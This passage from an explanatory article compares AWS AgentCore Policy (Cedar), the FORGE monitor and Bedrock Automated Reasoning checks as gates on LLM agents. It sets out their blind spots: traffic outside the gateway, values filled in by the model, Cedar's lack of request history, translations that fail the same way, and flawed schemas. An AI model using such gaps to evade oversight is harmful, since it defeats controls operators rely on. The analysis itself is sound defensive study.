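Once a customer attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks everything that no policy permits, including tools that nobody considered when writing the policies. AWS calls the gateway "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", but in the same article it limits this claim to tool traffic that goes through the gateway. FORGE's guarantee similarly covers only actions that pass through its monitor.

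The facts available to a policy limit it more tightly. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that the service generates the Cedar schema from the gateway's list of tools, and this schema defines what a policy can express. If the payment tool takes only a supplier and an invoice number, a rule has no ownership data to test. The company could add a field for the supplier's owner to the tool, but if the language model fills it in, the gate will apply an exact rule to a value that may be wrong. It would be safer for the payment tool to look up ownership itself and run a further check before paying.

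Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests, which Mondl and colleagues point out makes it hard to require steps in a particular order. FORGE could require a security scan after the last edit because it records the agent's history, while a Cedar policy would need another program to supply that history as data. Cedar can't block harmful statements the agent makes to a customer either.

In June 2026, AWS added support for Bedrock Guardrails to AgentCore Policy, as Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports. Guardrails is a separate service that filters content, partly with trained classifiers. The gate can now cover dangers that are hard to describe with fields and values, such as abusive language. However, some decisions can now depend on a trained classifier, so the proofs about Cedar no longer cover everything that determines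 the result.

### Checking an answer instead of an action

Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks apply logic to text. AWS previewed them in December 2024 and made them generally available in August 2025. A customer uploads a policy document, and a language model turns it into variables and rules that the customer can correct. When a chatbot later answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables, and a solver checks the translation against the rules.

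Suppose the policy is that the company may pay a supplier if and only if a manager has signed the invoice and no sanctioned party controls the supplier. The chatbot writes that kim, a manager, signed i7, so the company may pay delta. This conclusion is consistent with the rules but doesn't follow from them, because the text doesn't state who controls delta. The service labels this claim "satisfiable", which corresponds to the earlier verdict "unknown". If the text also stated that no sanctioned party controls delta, the claim would be "valid". If it stated that acme controls delta, the claim would be "invalid". The service therefore leaves the claim undecided when ownership information is missing, whereas Cedar allows the payment.

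Because translation can be uncertain, the service produces several translations and compares them. The customer sets the share that must agree. If too few agree, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous and gives no verdict on the claim. Raising the required share should reduce mistakes but will leave more answers unchecked. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because the models may all mistranslate a phrase in the same way.

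AWS advertises a best-case figure of "up to 99% verification accuracy". Sam Bayless and colleagues at AWS reported in 2025 that a similar method, which cross-checks redundant translations, exceeded 99% soundness on their benchmarks, meaning it very rarely certified a claim that didn't follow. A system can score high on soundness by certifying very little, so a customer also needs to know how many correct answers it leaves without a verdict.

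Even a correct "valid" result depends on the text's premises. If the chatbot wrongly states that nobody under sanctions controls delta, the solver will accept that as a premise. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's own software has to decide whether to withhold the answer.

### Approved requests that the author meant to forbid

Amazon's experience is good evidence that solvers can answer policy questions quickly enough for daily use and that engineers can maintain the tools, but it is much weaker evidence that the policies are right. A gateway can count the requests it allowed and blocked, but the people who wrote the policy would have to review a random sample of the allowed requests to estimate how many were mistakes. Neither the number of solver queries nor AWS's accuracy figure for text answers measures the rate of these mistakes.

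Such mistakes are also seldom obvious. Vatsa and colleagues compare them with memory bugs, which people can notice because they can crash a program. The program doesn't crash when one user reads another's record, and that access is a defect only if it violates a policy, which the code may not contain.

Their experiments suggest how common the mistakes could be when a language model writes the policy, which AgentCore also allows. They had a model write 200 Cedar policies from written requirements and compared each with an independently prepared reference policy. Only 132 (66%) permitted exactly the same requests as the reference. With their own system, in which a reviewer approves small pieces of the policy's meaning and a solver checks the whole, 178 did. In a separate test on requirements from healthcare, education and conference management, the policies the model wrote directly decided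 109 of 253 requests correctly, while those from the new system decided 268 of 270 correctly. These figures come from the system's developers, who did not test AWS's translator or policies in use. The figures also don't separate requests wrongly allowed from requests wrongly refused.

One of their examples shows how a mistake in the schema can pass every later check. A musician wants her bandmates to be able to download her new album. If the schema gives each user a role and the rule requires the role "band member", then a member of any band can download it. The policy is valid Cedar. A solver that uses the same schema can't detect the problem because the schema can't express which band a person belongs to, so somebody has to notice it when reviewing the schema.
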